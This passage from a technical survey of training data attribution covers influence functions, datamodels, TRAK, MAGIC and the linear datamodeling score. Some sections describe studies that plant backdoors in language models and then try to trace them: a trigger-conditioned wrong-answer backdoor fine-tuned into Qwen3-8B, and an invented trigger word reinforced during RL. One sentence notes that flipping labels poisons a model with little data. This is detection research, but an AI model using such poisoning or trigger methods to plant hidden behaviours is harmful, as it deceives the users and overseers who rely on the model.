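| Influence function | Loss on the query | Add a tiny weight | Re-optimise nearby |
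| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour | Remove the example | Retrain |

Two methods can therefore disagree because they answer different questions, even if both answers are exact. They can also disagree because of approximation error, meaning that at least one of them poorly estimates the answer to its own question. Comparing two rankings cannot separate these explanations. To measure approximation error, a researcher has to fix all three choices and compare the estimate with an exact answer to the same question.

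The entry for feature similarity is surprising, because a similarity score involves no training. Li and colleagues construct a case in which it does. A model turns each input x into a list of features φ(x), and its output is the dot product of those features with a list of weights w. They freeze the features and take one training step that raises the output on a document z, regardless of the document's label. The step adds ηφ(z) to the weights, where η is the step size, so the output on the query rises by exactly

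η φ(q) · φ(z)

This is the similarity between the query and the document, multiplied by a constant. In the Ida Brandt example, the features could record which words a text contains, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The dot product is then the number of shared words. Document C ("Where was Ida Holm born?") shares four words with the query, so one such step on C raises the output on the query by 4η. The same step on document D, from which the model learned the answer format, does not change that output.

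A similarity score can thus be an exact measure of influence, and the mathematics doesn't sharply distinguish similarity scores from influence scores. The difference is whether anyone wants to know about the training step that the score describes. Nobody trains a language model by raising the same single output for every document, regardless of what the document says, and the zero for D doesn't show what the model would do if D were missing from its real training set.

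### Exact answers that disagree

To isolate the mismatch between questions, Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The model's training loss has a single minimum, which they could find almost exactly. They changed one of the three choices at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training pictures for each of 1,000 queries. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

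| Choice that differs | The two versions | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, or lead of the correct answer over its closest rival | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss, or logit of the correct answer | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal, or extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal, or extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step, or five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step, or the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

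A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before converting its scores into probabilities. Raising every answer's logit by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, which is one reason examples rank differently by logit than by loss.

In the last row, the two rankings put only 52% of pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. One ranking describes the effect of a single further training step and the other describes where the minimum would move, so their disagreement doesn't make either a poor estimate of the other. As in the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the minimum moves furthest in directions where the rest of the data gives the loss little curvature, while a single step doesn't depend on that curvature. Li and colleagues used damping of 0.01 for the inverse Hessian, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because very heavy damping makes the formula rank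 examples as a dot product does.

The two rankings agreed more about the most influential pictures. On average, 38% of the pictures in the top 5% of one ranking were also in the top 5% of the other, compared with 5% by chance. Someone who only wanted a shortlist to inspect would therefore find more agreement than they would expect from the τ of 0.043.

With the question fixed, the estimates ranked examples less accurately as the training step or the extra weight grew, as expected of approximation error. In a small neural network, the rankings for one step and for the inverse-Hessian response were again almost unrelated (τ = 0.058). Unlike in logistic regression, the rankings for removal and for extra weight were also almost unrelated, and for at least 89% of examples the two gave effects of opposite sign. The non-convergence gap could explain this. If further optimisation lowers the query's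 loss whatever happens to the example, removing the example and giving it more weight will both appear to help.

### Tracing a planted behaviour

Li and colleagues also tested these choices in practice by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, in Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt mentioned both a "Review Set" and an active "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 mentioned the protocol with a "Practice Set" and had the right answer. The other 4,000 did not mention the protocol. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that met both conditions, and was about 94% accurate on the controls.

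The task was to rank the poisoned examples above all the others. Li and colleagues scored each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. At any point in the list, precision is the share of examples up to that point that are poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned examples found by then. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each poisoned example. If a list of five has poisoned examples in first and fourth place, precision is 1 at first place and 1/2 at fourth, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10 here because a tenth of the examples are poisoned.

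They then removed the top 500 examples in each ranking, or 10% of the data, and trained the model again.

| Ranking | AUPRC | Poisoned examples in the top 500 | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, lead over the closest rival | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
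| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 49% | 56.8% |
| Random | 0.105 | 11% | 80.9% |
| All poisoned examples | 1.000 | 100% | 5.0% |

Measuring the right behaviour improved the ranking from mediocre to good. The backdoor changes only the answer, while the explanation before it remains correct. A loss averaged over the whole response therefore comes mostly from words that the backdoor does not affect. Yu and colleagues found the same dilution in training documents about invented functions, but here it occurs in the query.

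Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal states, did about as well as TracIn with the loss on the whole response. It is unclear which did better because both scores varied widely over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.22. Similarity also tended to mistakenly rank harmless examples highly when they mentioned the protocol. These examples made up 21% of its top 500, twice their share of a random selection, compared with 0.1% for TracIn with the answer logit.

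The removal test is the strongest evidence here because it does not assume that the poisoned examples caused the behaviour. It also shows how redundant they were, since removing three-quarters of them was enough to eliminate the attack. Another method removed 22% and left the attack's success rate at 79.5%. The leave-one-out effect of any single poisoned example must therefore have been close to zero, as with the 50 documents about one invented function.

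Using the answer logit was not enough. With it, a gradient dot product taken only at the end of training scored 0.221, and TRAK scored 0.193. The query also had to match. When Li and colleagues kept the protocol in the question but asked about the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061.

Results on two other models were mixed. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, TracIn scored 0.855 with the answer logit and 0.246 with the response loss. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack succeeded only 49% of the time, the scores were 0.464 and 0.115, and representation similarity scored higher, at 0.626. That similarity score also varied widely between runs, but it rules out any general claim that gradient methods beat similarity at this task.

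In a further test on Qwen3-8B, 500 training examples had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations taken from other questions, on the same topic where possible. The answer logit and the answer's lead over its closest rival both worked well for finding the wrong answers, scoring from 0.64 to 0.94 depending on the method, while the explanation loss scored at most 0.13. The explanation loss worked better than either for finding the mismatched explanations. With the gradient dot product, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer's lead.

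Li and colleagues used the same task to test how much gradient methods differ from similarity methods. A gradient dot product is a similarity weighted by two signals: how the query's outputs affect the chosen behaviour, and how the training loss pushes the outputs on the example. Adding both signals to representation similarity raised its score for finding wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984, but neither signal was enough alone.

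A mismatch between questions does not explain all the results. Li and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and used each method to find the wrong labels. TracIn did best with the logit of the correct class (0.602, compared with 0.349 for the loss). LiSSA did best with the correct class's lead over its closest rival (0.587), and did worse with the logit (0.421) than with the loss (0.535). If the only problem were choosing a behaviour that fits the task, the same behaviour should have worked best for both methods. Some of the difference probably comes from how each method's errors interact with the behaviour it measures.

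This makes the choice difficult in a real investigation, where nobody has a list of the poisoned or mislabelled examples to score a ranking against. Li and colleagues recommend trying several behaviours that fit the task and, where possible, retraining without the selected examples.

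## Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC: forecasting models trained on other data

An influence function describes how a trained model would shift if one example counted slightly less, but in deep networks it often predicts the effect of retraining poorly. A developer who has to delete one photographer's pictures needs to know how a model trained without them would behave. Several methods forecast that behavior directly, and researchers test the forecasts by training models on other subsets of the data.

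### Datamodels and the forecasting task

The task has four steps:

1. Choose a subset S of the training set, such as a random half.
2. Train a model on S alone, using the original procedure.
3. Measure one output of that model on the query, f(S).
4. Forecast f(S) from the list of examples in S, without training anything.

*Datamodels* treats forecasting as an ordinary supervised learning problem. Each input is a training subset, written as a list of ones and zeros for the examples present and absent, and the target is the measured output of a model trained on that subset. The fitted function receives no information about what the examples contain.

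The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on one GPU. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week. The researchers used the same classifiers to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images, with a coefficient for each training photograph.

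The output was the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. A positive margin means a correct answer. Recording only whether each answer was right would have discarded the classifier's confidence, and least-squares regression handles yes-or-no outcomes badly.

For m trained models, the regression chooses coefficients w that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (forecast for Sⱼ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

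where the forecast is the sum of the coefficients of the photographs in Sⱼ, plus an intercept. Without the second term, this is essentially the linear fit that gave Banzhaf values in the Ida Brandt example. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few photographs. It matters a great deal. Without it, a fit to 300,000 models had a larger error on new subsets than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ.

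To test the datamodels, the researchers drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 classifiers on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between forecast and actual margins was above 0.99. This figure pools many test images, so some of the correlation comes from some images being easier than others, whatever the subset. The linear relation was also strong for individual images.

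### The linear datamodeling score

Few developers can train a model thousands of times, so most methods estimate attribution scores from one model or a few. *TRAK* introduced a common test for them, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It adds up a method's scores for the examples in each random subset, then compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the outputs of models trained on the subsets. If τᵢ is the score of example i and ρ is the rank correlation,

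LDS = ρ between the values f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ) and the sums Σ τᵢ over S₁, …, Sₘ

Suppose that a training set has four examples, W, X, Y and Z, with scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2. There are six subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Forecast rank | Actual output | Actual rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 7 | 1 | 2.9 | 2 | 1 |
| W, Y | 5 | 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, Y | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 |
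| W, Z | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 | 1 |
| X, Z | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Y, Z | −1 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference in ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 4 and m is 6, so the LDS is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Researchers average this figure over many queries. *TRAK* used 2,000 queries and 100 random halves of the training data, with five models trained on each half.

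The LDS compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size. The developer who halves every score to pay contributors less would get the same LDS. A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the scores correctly separate helpful examples from harmful ones. Because all the subsets are the same size, adding 10 to every score in the table would raise every sum by 20 and leave the ranks unchanged, even though Z's score would change from −2 to 8.

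### TRAK: turning a network into a logistic regression

Fitting a datamodel is close to the best possible strategy for a high LDS, but it requires too much training for large models. TRAK replaces most of that training with a calculation on gradients:

1. Linearise the model. Near the trained parameters, treat the output as a straight-line function of the parameters, with the gradient as its slope. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer, f = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss for logistic regression. The network has become a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient.
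2. Project the gradients. Random mixing, as in TrackStar, shortens each one from millions of numbers to a few thousand.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each example. Statisticians have long had a formula for this in logistic regression. In TRAK's simplified version, the score of example i is φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). Here φ(q) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the query and the example, Φ is the table of all the training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct answer.
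4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest scores to exactly zero.

Suppose each gradient in step 3 is a single number. The query's gradient is 2 and two training examples have gradients of 1 and 3, so ΦᵀΦ is 1 + 9 = 10. The model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the examples' correct answers, which leaves 0.1 and 0.5 as the final factors. The scores are then 2 × 1/10 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 2 × 3/10 × 0.5 = 0.3. The first example scores low partly because the model already predicts it well.

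Step 4 reduces the effect of random differences between training runs. Training on different subsets also helps when two documents state the same fact, because some of the models will have trained on only one of them, and that document's effect can show up in those models' gradients.

*TRAK* reports accuracy comparable to that of datamodels on image and text classifiers, using on average less than a hundredth of the computation. The comparison favours TRAK slightly, because the researchers chose the amount in step 5 to maximise the LDS on a set of trained models.

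### MAGIC: differentiating through a whole training run

TRAK and datamodels both forecast what a newly trained model would do on average. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, aims to forecast what one particular model would have done if trained on different data. It fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, so the same data always produces the same model.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight. The calculation follows the actual training updates, so it doesn't assume, as the inverse-Hessian formula does, that training has reached a minimum.

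Suppose a model's one parameter, θ, starts at 0, and the loss on an example z is (θ − z)²/2. Training takes one step on the example 2 and one on the example 4, each with step size 0.5. The first step moves θ to 1, and the second moves it halfway from 1 to 4, to 2.5. MAGIC works backwards:

- The second step moved θ by 1.5, and nothing came after it, so the effect of the example 4 is 1.5.
- The first step moved θ by 1, but the second step then halved every difference in θ, so the effect of the example 2 is 0.5.

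The forecast for removing the example 2 is therefore θ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and retraining gives exactly 2. The forecast for removing the example 4 is 1, which is also right. But the forecast for removing both is 0.5, while retraining gives 0.

MAGIC starts with the gradient of the query's output at the final parameters and carries it back through training one step at a time, adding up the contribution of each example in each batch. A real run has thousands of steps, and storing every intermediate state of the model would take too much memory, so MAGIC keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

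Ilyas and Engstrom tested the forecasts by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's forecasts were also about the right size, while those of the other two methods had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason that the forecast of 0.5 was wrong in the two-step example.

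MAGIC leads partly because the test scored forecasts of one particular training run. Even a perfect forecast of the average model would make errors about a single run, and those errors counted against TRAK and EK-FAC. The small removals also affect the size of the gap. Removing 1% of the data changes the average output very little, so the peculiarities of the run can matter more.

MAGIC works only if the final model responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so developers may have to adjust them first. They can also train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

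### Spreading the cost over many queries

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so a thousand queries would take it more than ten days on the same GPU.

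Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share backward passes among queries. One backward pass can differentiate any weighted combination of query outputs. A forward pass then measures how far each query's scores point in the same direction as the combined scores.

Suppose two training examples have effects of 3 and 1 on one query, and 1 and 3 on another. A backward pass for the sum of the two queries gives 4 and 4. The forward pass shows that the two queries contribute equally to this result, so the estimated effects on each query are 2 and 2. These estimates have the right total for each query, but they don't show which example affects it more. More passes with different combinations of queries recover more of this detail.

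Chen and colleagues developed two ways to choose the combinations. They designed MAGE to minimise the total squared error of the scores and SPELL to achieve a high LDS. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries after removing a random 1% of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 92-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories.

| Choice of combinations | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
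|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Single queries | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

MAGIC, with all 500 backward passes, scored 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on TinyStories. Using a fifth of the passes roughly halved the score. SPELL is the best of the options here that need less compute, but it does not yet make MAGIC's accuracy practical for large numbers of queries.

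Measured by LDS, MAGE did no better than random combinations. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, though, its scores were much closer to the exact ones than SPELL's (a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78). Squared error depends mostly on the queries with the largest effects, whereas LDS counts every query equally. A researcher looking for the examples that drive the largest changes in a model's behaviour might therefore reasonably prefer MAGE.

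### How training noise limits the score

For methods that forecast the average model, the LDS has a ceiling below 1. The average output for a subset is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a few training runs, and even a perfect forecast will not match a noisy estimate exactly. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate the size of this effect. If r is the correlation with the true averages, the correlation with averages over R training runs is

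r / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between the true averages of different subsets. (It is unrelated to the λ in the datamodel regression.) Vary and colleagues estimated this ratio for three combinations of model and data, using random halves of the training set. The last two columns follow from the formula with r = 1.

| Model and data | λ | Highest possible correlation, one run | Highest possible correlation, five runs |
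|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, the random seed affects a typical prediction more than the choice of which 25,000 photographs to train on. A method that scores 0.6 there with five runs per subset may therefore be better than one that scores 0.7 on QNLI. But noise doesn't explain every low score. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 on WikiText-2 with five runs per subset. Dividing by 0.96 raises this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

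The correction requires at least two runs on each subset. Suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 5 across subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 6. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 3, so the true averages have a variance of 5 − 3 = 2. The measured correlation is then too low by a factor of √(5/2), or 1.58.

Vary and colleagues checked their estimates against held-out runs. On CIFAR-10, two runs per subset with the correction gave a less biased score than 20 runs per subset without it. They also reproduced the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half of the training runs. A separate correction, for the bias from ranking a limited number of subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96.

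These corrections reduce the compute the test needs and make its scores easier to compare, but they do not improve the forecasts, and the target is still the average model.

### One run, the average run and the spread between runs

The average over training runs is a sensible forecast for a developer planning to train a new model without certain documents, because the developer cannot know how the new run will turn out. It is less suited to someone who wants to know whether a document affected the answer of a model already in use, because that question is about one run.

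Single-run forecasts are more general than forecasts of the average model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-run forecasts over many random seeds would give a perfect forecast of the average model, but a forecast of the average can't be turned into one for a single run. But the single-run question is more artificial, because when MAGIC removes an example, every other example keeps its place in the training order. A developer who deleted a document and retrained would normally get a different order too.

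Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose a model trained with a certain document always gives a particular answer a probability of 0.5. Without the document, half of the runs give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but removing the document would change the probability in any particular run by 0.4 and make the next model's probability much harder to predict.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose forecasting the whole range of outcomes. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs over training runs with the example and the distribution without it. This difference can be a change in the mean or variance, or a distance between the two distributions. To estimate it without retraining, they train several models on all the data, then differentiate through each run to forecast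 where it would have ended without the example.

In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used their forecasts to identify images of handwritten digits whose removal would change an output's variance far more than its mean, and retraining confirmed the forecasts. A developer who wants consistent results could use such forecasts to find data that makes training less repeatable. Finding this data would not improve a method's standard LDS, which averages the outputs for each subset before ranking them.

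### Chosen removals

People usually delete data that has something in common, such as one person's pictures or every document that makes a certain claim. A good LDS on random subsets doesn't guarantee a good forecast for these removals. In the Ida Brandt example, even a linear forecast that was accurate for nearly all of its training sets was badly wrong about the effect of removing A and B together.

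Larger groups make the problem worse. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out half of one of them on average, and even a random half of the data will almost never leave out all 50. The LDS therefore gives almost no information about how the model would behave without the whole group. Ilyas and Engstrom name unlearning as a possible use of MAGIC, but they tested only random removals, as did Chen and colleagues.

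*Datamodels* did test chosen removals. For each test image, the researchers selected between 10 and 1,280 training photographs to remove, using five methods, including selection by similarity and by the size of the datamodel's coefficients. They then retrained without those photographs and compared the change in margin with the sum of their coefficients. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. These figures pool removals of very different sizes, and larger removals usually have larger effects, so forecasts may be less accurate among removals of the same size. The results are still good evidence that datamodels fitted to random subsets can forecast the effects of chosen removals, at least for these image classifiers.

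The researchers then used the datamodels to find out how few training photographs a correct prediction depends on. This question is about retraining from the start, so a list of similar photographs cannot answer it, and trying every possible removal would take far too long. Their search had four steps:

1. Use the datamodel's largest coefficients to pick the 10 photographs whose removal should lower the margin most, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on.
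2. Retrain a few models without each group and measure the average margin.
3. Estimate the group size at which the margin would reach zero, and add 20% to be safe.
4. Retrain without a group of that size and check that the models now misclassify the image.

They tried this on 300 test images, and the final check succeeded for over 90% of them. Removing 40 or fewer of the 50,000 photographs was enough to cause an error for a fifth of the images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half. When the researchers instead chose photographs by influence functions, TracIn or similarity, even the best of these methods had to remove more than 600 to change the prediction for a fifth of the images. The photographs with the largest coefficients tended to look like the test image, but resemblance alone was a poor guide to which photographs the prediction depended on.

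Mislabeling training photographs affected predictions more than removing them. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to change the prediction. A data-poisoning attacker who can alter labels therefore needs to control much less data than one who can only delete examples.

All of these tests used small models, because each requires many training runs. A datamodel fitted to small models may not forecast a large one accurately, because its coefficients describe one training procedure, including the size of the network, and the larger model may learn from different examples. Chang and colleagues saw some sign of this in their fact-tracing experiments, where the passages TrackStar retrieved were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger. A developer would need to retrain at the larger size at least a few times to check the forecasts.

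### Reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next round of responses. Removing an early response from training therefore changes what the model writes later, and attribution scores calculated from the recorded responses leave out this effect.

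Attribution is difficult in this setting even when the later data stays the same. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested whether gradient methods could find its cause. The model learned to answer prompts containing "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both invented words. Ten ordinary training examples introduced the association. Some responses containing "QZXBT" then received a large bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps. A good method should rank these responses first.

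The table gives the share of bonus responses among each method's top k choices, where k is the total number of bonus responses. The three runs differed only in their random seeds.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

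The gradient methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking steps by the size of the gradient, without reference to the behaviour, did slightly better in two of the three runs. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt, and if the scores are all equal, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made the scores unequal, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients, and the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something.

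Nautiyal had calculated only one gradient for each step, which cannot distinguish the responses within it. With a separate gradient for each response and a correction for the response's fluency, the results varied between runs and between sets of responses generated by the same model. In run 2, scoring by the gradient's direction ranked a bonus-style response (one containing "QZXBT") above another response to the same prompt 62% of the time with the first set and 53% with the second, compared with 50% by chance.

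The planted responses do seem to have been a cause. In an earlier, similar experiment, where the bonus continued throughout training, Nautiyal removed the bonus responses and retrained. The share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

In all three runs, the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed consistently in the direction of the behaviour. Averaging over a whole response hid the few tokens that mattered, as it had in the fact-tracing experiments. The target also had to come from responses in which the model had produced the word itself. When Nautiyal placed "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, the agreement disappeared, and in one run the gradients pointed the opposite way.
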